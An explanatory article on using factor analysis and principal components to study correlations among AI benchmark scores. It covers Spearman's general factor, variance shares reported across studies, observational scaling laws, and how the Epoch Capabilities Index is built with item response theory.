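# Factor analysis of AI benchmark scores: can one capability measure check another?

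## What does a factor analysis of benchmark scores do?

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining why many measurements tend to rise and fall together. It takes a large set of correlated scores and estimates a few unobserved variables, called factors, and how strongly each score depends on each factor. Psychologists developed the method in the early twentieth century to study human mental tests. In the past few years, researchers have applied it to AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that developers and outside testers use to compare models.

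The method bears on a dispute about AI progress. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, and they no longer separate the best models once those models get close to it. Researchers have responded with measures that have no fixed maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, places models on a single scale using their scores on 41 benchmarks. The time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model finishes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

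The ECI and the time horizon have both climbed, and people cite one in support of the other. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and called this consistent with a 40% acceleration in the time horizon that October. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that the horizons of recent models double about every 3.5 months. Because METR's coding tasks might be responsible for that pace, the post used the ECI as a "sanity check" and found that progress there had also roughly doubled its pace. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, doubts that this agreement is corroboration. He argues that both measures may have picked up the same distortion in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and the tests shifted towards reasoning.

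The significance of the agreement depends on what the two measures share. If both reflect a broad ability that helps with most intellectual work, a rise in either is evidence about tasks that neither includes. But the overlap could be much narrower. The tasks behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, but warned that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

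Results from November 2026 make the narrow reading hard to dismiss. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on work that required judgment, and METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

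Factor analysis turns "what the measures share" into a quantity that one can estimate.

### The score matrix and the positive manifold

A factor analysis starts with a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Each cell holds the model's score on that benchmark, if somebody has measured it. The benchmarks in one analysis are called its battery. Since benchmarks differ in difficulty and spread, analysts usually standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 is then one standard deviation above the average for the models in the table. Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so a battery of p benchmarks has a total variance of p.

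The correlation between benchmarks j and k is the average product of their standardised scores:

rⱼₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢⱼ zᵢₖ

Here n is the number of models, and zᵢⱼ is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is high when models that score above average on one benchmark mostly score above average on the other. Standardising removes differences in difficulty, so two benchmarks can correlate at 0.9 even if a typical model scores 20% on one and 80% on the other.

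Psychologists call it a positive manifold when all, or nearly all, the correlations between tests in a battery are positive. A battery need not have one, since some correlations would be negative if, for example, developers had to give up skill in law to gain skill in algebra. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a positive manifold in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. All 66 correlations were positive. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73, compared with an average of about 0.45 to 0.50 in human test batteries.

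### Spearman's argument from human tests

Inferring a single underlying factor from a table of positive correlations goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, started from the example of two people whose fortunes rise and fall together because both hold shares in the same stock. He reasoned that a correlation between two series that is too large for chance likewise points to something common to both, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

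His samples were small. At a village school, he tested how finely the 24 oldest children could distinguish pitch, brightness and weight, and collected three people's rankings of how clever or sensible the children were. At a preparatory school, he used boys' examination rankings in Classics, French, English and mathematics, along with a pitch test and a ranking in music.

He first corrected for measurement error, because noise in either test lowers the correlation between them. His correction divides the average correlation between two groups of tests by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. For the village children, the sensory tests correlated with the intelligence rankings at 0.38. The rankings correlated among themselves at 0.55 and the sensory tests among themselves at 0.25, so the corrected correlation was 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1. What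 the rankings had in common therefore seemed to be the same as what the sensory tests had in common.

Spearman tested the new formula on a case where he knew the answer. He had a man and a woman shoot at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52 because neither shot perfectly. The formula corrected this to 1.00, the true correlation between the bands they had aimed at.

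His other argument concerns the pattern of the whole table. These are the correlations he observed among the 22 boys who took music lessons:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
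| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

With few exceptions, the correlations get smaller towards the right and bottom of the table. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy, and one common factor would produce it. Suppose each subject depends on the factor to its own degree, and the correlation between two subjects is the product of their degrees. Then a subject that depends heavily on the factor will correlate more strongly with all the others, and the ratio between two rows should be the same in every column. The ratio of the Classics row to the maths row is 1.24 for French, 1.22 for English and 1.24 for music. It is 1.47 for pitch, so the fit is good but not perfect.

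Spearman then estimated each activity's correlation with general intelligence at 0.99 for Classics, 0.92 for French, 0.86 for mathematics, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for telling weights apart. He concluded that one common function, "or group of functions", accounts for all the correlation between activities that are at all dissimilar. He found an exception for similar activities. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, what the Latin pair shared had a correlation of only 0.86 with what the French pair shared. He estimated that about a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to that language.

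Later psychologists kept Spearman's general factor but gave it a smaller role. According to Ilić and Gignac, it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in human test performance, and one leading scheme lists about 16 broad abilities beneath it. Spearman declined to say what the factor was psychologically.

He also knew that a variable outside the tests can distort a correlation. In a younger village group, children with finer pitch discrimination appeared to be less intelligent, with a correlation of −0.25. Both measurements were related to age, and after he allowed for age and measurement error, the correlation became +0.41. The group was too small to establish much, and he used it mainly as a warning. In a table of AI models, release date or model size could distort correlations in the same way.

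### The factor model

The modern form of Spearman's idea is one equation. A score equals a loading times a factor, plus a remainder:

zᵢⱼ = λⱼ fᵢ + eᵢⱼ

- zᵢⱼ is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j.
- fᵢ is model i's position on the factor. Nobody observes it directly. By convention it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models.
- λⱼ (lambda) is the loading of benchmark j, the strength with which that benchmark depends on the factor. With one factor and standardised scores, it equals the correlation between the benchmark and the factor.
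- eᵢⱼ is the remainder, the part of the score that the factor leaves unexplained. It mixes ability peculiar to that benchmark with plain measurement error.

The model assumes that the remainders are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. The variance of each benchmark therefore splits into λⱼ², which it shares with the other benchmarks, and 1 − λⱼ², which is unique to it. The correlation between two benchmarks is therefore the product of their loadings, rⱼₖ = λⱼ λₖ, which is the rule behind Spearman's hierarchy. A factor on which every benchmark loads positively is a general factor.

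The product rule also makes the model testable. If two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.8 but their loadings predict only 0.6, the residual correlation is 0.2. When several benchmarks have residual correlations like this, the analyst can add another factor for that group, with its own loadings, as Spearman's Latin and French exercises would have required. Deciding how many factors to add takes judgment as well as arithmetic.

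A good fit does not show that the factor is a real thing inside the models. Any common cause that affects all the benchmark scores in proportion to their loadings would produce the same correlations, and so would several causes that always vary together.

### Components and factors

Principal component analysis often appears in the same studies and produces similar-looking tables. It works differently. A principal component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores:

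cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + wₚzᵢₚ

The analyst chooses the weights, whose squares must add up to 1, so that c varies as much as possible across models. The next component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. All p components together reproduce the score matrix exactly, including its noise.

A component summarises all the variance in the table, whereas a factor describes only common variance, the part that benchmarks share, and leaves the rest of each benchmark's variance separate. The difference may be small when compressing a table or ranking models, but it matters more when working out what the scores measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that methods built on principal components ignore measurement error, so the capabilities they extract overfit the benchmarks in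 the table and generalise less well to new ones.

### Three benchmarks at 0.7

A small example shows how far the two methods can differ on identical data. Suppose every pair of benchmarks in a battery of p has the same correlation r, and r is positive. No benchmark stands out, so the first component weights them all equally, at 1/√p. The sum of p standardised scores has a variance of p (1 for each benchmark) plus p(p − 1)r (r for each ordered pair). Multiplying by the squared weight, 1/p, leaves 1 + (p − 1)r. As the total variance is p, the first component's share is

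(1 + (p − 1)r)/p

Three benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7 give (1 + 1.4)/3, or 80%.

A single factor also fits these data perfectly. The product of any two loadings has to equal 0.7, so each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84, and the factor accounts for 70% of each benchmark's variance.

| | First principal component | Single factor |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of each benchmark | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 | √0.7 ≈ 0.84 |
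| Share of total variance | 80% | 70% |
| Shared variation left over between two benchmarks | −0.1 | 0 |

The extra ten points are variance specific to single benchmarks. The formula can be rewritten as r + (1 − r)/p, where the second term is the unshared variance included in the component. This term shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows. With 40 benchmarks correlated at 0.7, the component's share is 71%, almost the same as the factor's. A percentage based on only a few benchmarks can mislead, because even with three uncorrelated benchmarks, the first component accounts for a third of the variance.

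The factor explains 70% of the total variance but all of the common variance, meaning the variance the benchmarks share. An author could truthfully write that one dimension explains 80%, 70% or 100% of the variance in this table, depending on the method and the denominator.

Suppose a model scores 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations above average on the three benchmarks. The first component alone reconstructs each score as 1.0, the average of the three, which leaves residuals of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. The standard estimate of the model's factor position is 1.05, which predicts 0.84 × 1.05, or about 0.88, on each benchmark and leaves residuals of about +0.62, +0.12 and −0.38. The factor prediction is closer to zero because the method treats part of any high average as luck or as skill specific to those three tests. The +0.62 could mean that the model is unusually good at whatever only the first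 benchmark requires, or it could be noise. One model's scores on three benchmarks are not enough to tell which.

Real loadings are unequal, and calculating them takes at least three benchmarks. With one factor, the first benchmark's loading is √(r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃), where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second benchmarks. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions correlates at 0.80 with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and at 0.73 with a composite of school mathematics. GSM8K and the school composite correlate at 0.67. The loadings are 0.93 for the statistics and algebra composite, 0.86 for GSM8K and 0.78 for school mathematics. In the full 12-test analysis, the statistics and algebra composite again had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96.

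The two methods also give different figures on a full set of benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac averaged the squares of the 12 general-factor loadings, which gave 65.6% of total variance. An average correlation of 0.73 across 12 tests implies that the first principal component explains roughly 75% or more. Part of the difference arises because their model also assigns some shared variance to a second factor for knowledge and reading. A reader who compared 75% in one study with 66% in another might think the second set of models was less uniform, but both figures can come from the same table.

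### How AI models differ from schoolchildren

The mathematics is the same whether the rows are children or language models. What one may conclude from it is not, for two reasons.

The usual estimates of uncertainty treat each model as an independent draw from a population, but a public leaderboard contains many slight variations on a few originals. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the repository Hugging Face. A clustering program removed near-duplicates and left 2,680. Another 264 had disappeared from the site three months later, and one more was a repeat under a differently capitalised name. The researchers then discarded models with the same number of parameters and very similar names, which left 591. The findings barely changed across larger and smaller versions of the sample, so near-copies do not seem to have created their general factor. Still, two models with unrelated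 names can derive from the same base model, and a filter on names will not catch that. Listing one company's commercial models in separate rows does not make them independent either. If a developer releases ten models that are all strong in mathematics and code and weak in history, the ten rows will make ability in mathematics and code look naturally linked, when the pattern may reflect one decision about training.

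Developers can see the tests their models will take, so scores may partly reflect practice. Spearman had a milder form of this problem with his pitch test. Of the 33 boys who took it, 22 were having music lessons, and they heard much finer differences than the rest. He dropped the other 11 so that everyone had a similar amount of practice, and the corrected correlation between pitch discrimination and school performance rose from 0.69 to 0.78. He could do this because he knew who had practised, which is often unknown for AI models. Kearns describes contamination, in which benchmark questions turn up in the training data and a model can score well from memory. Kearns also describes selective reporting of results on a popular leaderboard. Epoch AI accepts in its guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index*, that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that the ECI will then overrate their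 models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

Models also influence the benchmarks. Benchmark designers look for tasks that separate the current best models, and drop those that no longer do. Lewis stresses that models would therefore shape the battery even if no company ever trained towards a benchmark. Spearman's schoolboys could study for an examination, but they were not developed by people who had its questions, as models can be, and nobody revised their school subjects each term to keep separating the best pupils.

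## How much of the difference between models does one factor capture?

One factor usually captures at least half of the variation in benchmark scores. Published figures range from about 50% to over 90%, and the differences depend as much on the method as on the models.

### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor analysis of language models. It analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public test suite that covers skills such as question answering, summarisation and reasoning. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Three factors scored best on a measure that weighs fit against simplicity. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. These factors explained 33%, 31% and 17%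 of the variance, about 82% together. The researchers concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

The evidence for exactly three factors was weak. On one common index of fit, where 0.95 is the usual threshold, the three-factor solution scored 0.70. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, also produced three factors, but it used the same 29 models. Two of those models, OpenAI's largest InstructGPT models, account for almost 80% of the variation in scores on the reasoning factor. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average, and no other model scored much above 1. The factor may therefore partly reflect other ways those two differ from the rest.

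Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, is a more obvious explanation for the language-modelling factor. It correlated at −0.50 with language modelling and 0.44 with reasoning, so tuned models tended to predict ordinary text worse and reason better. A battery that tests both abilities will look less one-dimensional than one that tests only what users ask for.

Ilić and Gignac had no such test in their battery, and their average correlation was higher, at 0.73. They expected four separate abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. The four-factor model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same shape, supported one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. They accepted a model that added the second factor for knowledge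 and reading, along with three extra links between pairs of very similar tests.

The choice of tests explains part of the high average correlation. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of school and professional subjects. Five of those nine, covering history and general knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.94 to 0.99, so the battery in effect measured one ability five times. Keeping only the ethics and law test from those five lowers the average correlation among the remaining eight tests to 0.65.

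Test length also affects the correlations, because longer tests contain less measurement error. AI tests can run to thousands of questions, since models don't tire. The median reliability of the 12 tests was 0.97, compared with an average of 0.88 for the subtests of a standard adult IQ test, according to its manual. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. That is still above the human figure of 0.45 to 0.50, but the gap is much smaller than it is across all 12 tests.

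### Results for current models

Epoch AI publishes a matrix of rank correlations between benchmarks in its own database. Rank correlations compare the order of the models and ignore the distances between their scores, so two benchmarks that put the models in the same order have a correlation of 1, even if scores on only one of them are close to the maximum. Across 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI gives both numbers), the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

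The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is evidence for something broader than skill in one subject. But two rankings from different categories typically share only 46% of their variance (0.68 squared).

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis proper. Their scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, and covered 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of total variance. These were the loadings:

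| Benchmark | Main content | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | following precise instructions | 0.861 | 74% |
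| Terminal-Bench | tasks in a computer terminal | 0.834 | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge across many subjects | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ-Bench | customer service using software tools | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard academic questions | 0.768 | 59% |

The 75% is the average of the last column, where values range from 89% for GPQA Diamond to 59% for Humanity's Last Exam. It applies only to these 10 benchmarks, which are nearly all text. The same researchers gave 10 models a visual pattern puzzle from human intelligence testing, and the models' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm estimate, but a set of benchmarks that included several tests like that one would have a weaker general factor.

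In other recent analyses, one dimension also explains much more of the variation than the rest, but it is not always enough to describe the scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that the first principal component of 12 benchmarks explained 79.4% of total variance in July 2026. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two dimensions were needed to describe the main variation in a public 84-by-133 score matrix.

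### Why the published shares differ

One reason is the choice of method and denominator, which already gave different answers for the three benchmarks that correlated at 0.7. Zhu's table of 96 rows and 12 benchmarks gives four different answers. Its total variance is 12, of which the first principal component accounts for 9.53. Zhu also extracted three factors, whose squared loadings add up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, for a total common variance of 10.45.

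| Quantity | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One factor extracted, as a share of common variance | true by definition | 100% |
| First component, as a share of total variance | 9.53/12 | 79.4% |
| First of three factors, as a share of common variance | 7.79/10.45 | 74.5% |
| First of three factors, as a share of total variance | 7.79/12 | 64.9% |

The 72% that Kearns reports for an earlier set of models is a share of common variance, while the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues report is a share of total variance, so the similarity between the two figures means little.

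The share of variance that the first component captures also depends heavily on the range of models. Suppose that among models released in the same month, two benchmarks each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.4. If an analyst pools several years of models, and general progress adds a shared variance of 3 to both benchmarks, the correlation becomes (0.4 + 3)/(1 + 3), or 0.85. In a battery of 12 such benchmarks, the first component's share would rise from 45% to 86%, even though models of the same age would differ exactly as before.

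A wide range of ability among the models probably explains the highest figures. Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. The weakest model was Llama 2 70B Chat, from July 2023, and the strongest was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024. Scores on all five benchmarks rose steeply between those dates. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its correlation matrix, where the scores for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two models the same way. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why the time horizon correlates so well with other benchmarks even though current models differ on it.

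Nobody has run every model on every benchmark, so each analysis also has to handle missing scores. Zhu kept only the 96 of 421 rows that had all 12 scores, which limited the findings to models that somebody had thought worth testing on every benchmark. Epoch AI calculated each correlation in its matrix from the models that had scores on both benchmarks, sometimes as few as five. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, and its first component captured only about half of the variance. Filling gaps this way can weaken correlations, because the estimates are imprecise, or strengthen them, because it treats models that are alike on some benchmarks as alike on others. The analysis also included tests of video understanding and computer use, so its low figure may be due more to the wide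 range of benchmarks than to the filled gaps.

Analysts also differ in whether they transform the scores and in what they count as a model. A logit transformation replaces a score s, written as a fraction, with ln(s/(1 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in ability. Replacing scores with ranks also straightens out curved relationships. As for what counts as a model, many leaderboards list each configuration separately, meaning one model at one reasoning or effort setting. Zhu tested each of these choices on the first factor's share of common variance:

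| Version of the analysis | First factor's share of common variance |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, one row per configuration | 74.5% |
| Raw scores, one row per base model | 90.2% |
| Logit scores | 91.8% |
| Ranks | 94.5% |

These increases are suspiciously large. Going from configurations to base models removed only seven of the 96 rows, which can hardly have made the remaining models so much more alike. Zhu notes that these data only weakly determine the direction of the leading factor, and the variances support this. In the raw analysis, the second factor accounts for a variance of 2.34, but the second principal component of the same table has a variance of only 0.91. The second factor must therefore include some of the variation shared across the whole battery, so 74.5% understates how dominant the main dimension is. Part of the jump to 90% or more may come from the method placing its first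 axis differently, and that part would be weak evidence about the effects of ranks, logits or duplicate rows.

### The share mostly restates the average correlation

The formula for the first component's share, (1 + (p − 1)r)/p, assumed that all the correlations were equal. Real correlations differ, but the formula still gives a minimum for the share if r is their average. Equal weights on all benchmarks would capture exactly that minimum, and the first component uses the weights that capture the largest share, so its share is at least as large.

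The 12 benchmarks in Zhu's data have an average rank correlation of 0.79. With that average, the formula gives a minimum of (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81%, slightly more than the observed 79.4%. The observed figure is lower because the component is calculated from ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. For the component to capture 79.4%, the ordinary correlations can average at most about 0.78.

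Krakauer offers a second check, with averages and shares for the same four benchmarks in four periods:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

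The samples are far too small to show how AI models changed between periods, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. The component does clearly better than the formula only in the last period, presumably because the correlations there were uneven and the component gave more weight to the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with each other.

The formula also implies that the first component of Burnell and colleagues' table captured at least 58% of the variance, because the table has 27 tasks with an average correlation of 0.56. Their study argued against a single dimension, but its scores followed a pattern fairly similar to those in the studies that argued for one.

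A high average correlation and a dominant first component are therefore much the same fact, and neither shows why the benchmarks agree or whether a particular pair does. Multiplying the loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues found gives a predicted correlation of 0.87 for GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, which would share 76% of their variance. The predicted correlation for τ-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam is 0.63, with only 39% of variance shared. Both pairs belong to a battery in which one factor explains 75% of the variance, but a rise on one benchmark is much better evidence about the other in the first pair than in the second.

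## How are capability dimensions used to predict scores and build a single scale?

If benchmarks share most of their variance, a researcher can estimate some of a model's scores from the others. An observational scaling law uses this shared variance to predict scores on a new task from a few dimensions extracted from public benchmark scores. The ECI also relies on it to compress each model's results into one number, which lets Epoch AI compare models that have no benchmark in common.

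### Putting capabilities into a scaling law

An ordinary scaling law relates a model's error to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training it. In its simplest form, it is a straight line between two logarithms:

log Eᵢ ≈ β log Tᵢ + α

Here Eᵢ is the error of model i and Tᵢ is its training compute. The slope β is negative because error falls as compute increases. A benchmark error rate must be between 0 and 1, so researchers often replace log Eᵢ with the logit of Eᵢ, which turns the straight line into an S-shaped curve.

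Each such law holds only within a model family, a set of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes. A family with better training data will have a different α or β. Most open families come in three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable fit, and the compute used to train many commercial models is secret.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got round this by inserting a layer of capabilities between compute and the task. Their law has three parts:

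- Bᵢⱼ ≈ γⱼ · Sᵢ. The result of model i on public benchmark j is a weighted sum of the model's capabilities. Sᵢ is a short list of numbers, one for each capability.
- Sᵢ ≈ θ log Tᵢ + ν. Within a family, each capability changes in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. θ and ν differ between families.
- logit(Eᵢ) ≈ β · Sᵢ + α. Error on a new task follows an S-shaped curve in the same capabilities, and β and α are the same for every family.

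The third part, the main hypothesis, is that two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on the new task, even though one developer may need ten times as much compute as another to reach those capabilities. If so, a single curve can be used for dozens of model families.

Ruan and colleagues estimated the capabilities by running a principal component analysis on the scores of 77 base models, which are models before any tuning to follow requests. The models came from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, grade-school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual understanding. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The researchers interpreted the second as reasoning, because it emphasised mathematics and code, and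 the third as programming. Within families, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. (R² is the share of variance that a prediction explains.)

They also converted capability into a more familiar unit. For a given task, β · Sᵢ + α is a single number. Among the Llama 2 models, that number is roughly w log T + b, where w and b come from a straight-line fit. Solving for compute gives

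log T̄ᵢ = (β · Sᵢ + α − b)/w

T̄ᵢ is the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match model i on that task. If model i's developer trained more efficiently than Meta did, T̄ᵢ is larger than the compute model i actually used.

### Tests on "emergent" and agentic tasks

A law with three components and a free curve can easily fit the models it was built on, so Ruan and colleagues fitted it on weaker models and predicted the results of stronger ones. They usually split the models at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing.

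The researchers began with four tasks: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Earlier studies had described these tasks as emergent because performance seemed to jump from chance to competence at some model size. For the two arithmetic tasks, too many models below the cut-off were close to perfect, so the researchers lowered the cut-off to a quarter of its original value and removed the grade-school mathematics benchmark from the predictors. With many models plotted on one curve, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth. The components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did.

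The researchers also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions remained accurate. This test is better evidence than the original split because nobody could adjust the method to suit models that did not exist yet.

They have less evidence on agents. AgentBench and AgentBoard test models on tasks that require actions over many rounds. The researchers held out the top 10% of scorers, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The law accurately predicted all three held-out scores from much weaker models. The programming benchmark received a large weight in both predictions, an early sign that agentic and coding scores are closely related.

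These results describe an earlier generation of models. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark among the predictors, so GSM8K has little room to separate today's best models. A law for current models needs harder predictors and a new test of whether three components are enough. An observational law also can't forecast a future model's scores on its own, because it requires the model's scores on the predictor benchmarks, which can't be measured until the model exists. Such a forecast must also assume that the model's family will keep turning compute into capability at the same rate.

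### What later studies found

Later work gives reason to doubt that one kind of curve fits every task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on laws that predict task performance from a model's error at predicting text. Only 39% of the cases closely followed a linear trend, even after the scores were transformed, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced the fixed curve with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its errors on individual pieces of text. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for logistic scaling laws. Neither study used components of benchmark scores as predictors, so neither directly refutes Ruan and colleagues. But their success on four emergent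 tasks is weak evidence that a fifth will follow the same kind of curve.

The assumption that families differ only in efficiency is also questionable. If one developer's models are better at a task than other models with the same capabilities, a shared curve will be wrong for that whole family, however many models it contains. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related criticism that earlier benchmark scaling laws ignored systematic differences between families.

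As *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, earlier research found that training on test tasks can make performance look more predictable. If developers train for both the old benchmarks and the new one, the old scores will predict the new score partly because both reflect that training. A fair test therefore needs tasks that developers had no reason to prepare for.

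Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) propose judging methods of this kind by how efficiently they predict performance on unseen tasks. They collected the responses of 65 models to a pool of 109,564 questions to allow such comparisons. Prediction is a harder standard than variance explained. The 97% figure covers eight benchmarks already in the table, and some of it may be noise, given Kearns's objection to principal components.

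### The ECI as a test theory

The ECI comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The theory gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to AI models, with a whole benchmark in place of a question:

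sᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−aⱼ(Cᵢ − Dⱼ)))

- sᵢⱼ is the expected score of model i on benchmark j, between 0 and 1.
- Cᵢ is the model's capability.
- Dⱼ is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%.
- aⱼ is the slope. A benchmark with a steep slope moves from low to high scores over a short range of capability, usually because its tasks are of similar difficulty.

Taking the logit of both sides gives ln(sᵢⱼ/(1 − sᵢⱼ)) = aⱼCᵢ − aⱼDⱼ. This is the one-factor model with logits in place of standardised scores. The capability Cᵢ is model i's position on the factor, and the slope aⱼ corresponds to the loading.

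Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the observed ones, so they did not need to fill in the missing scores. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks and used no information about release dates or compute.

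Models with scores on both old and new benchmarks make it possible to put the benchmarks on one scale. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 90% on the old and 20% on the new. The logit of 0.9 is 2.20, and dividing by the slope of 0.1 puts the model 22 points above the old benchmark's difficulty. The logit of 0.2 is −1.39, which puts the model 14 points below the new benchmark's difficulty. The new benchmark is 36 points harder. If an early model scores 50% on the old benchmark and a recent one scores 50% on the new, the recent model is 36 points more capable, even though the two models have no benchmark in common.

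The calculation works only if both benchmarks measure the same ability. If the new benchmark had consisted of images and the linking model had been bad at vision, the method would have attributed the model's 20% score to a very hard test. It would then have placed the early and recent models too far apart on the scale.

Direct links can also be weak. In a table that Epoch AI published with an early version of the index, five models had scores on both GSM8K and the OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder mathematics exam. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the harder exam. Scores so close to the ends of the range provide little information about how far apart the two benchmarks are in difficulty, so their positions on the scale depend mostly on other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

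### Anchors and revisions

The scores don't determine the units of capability. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

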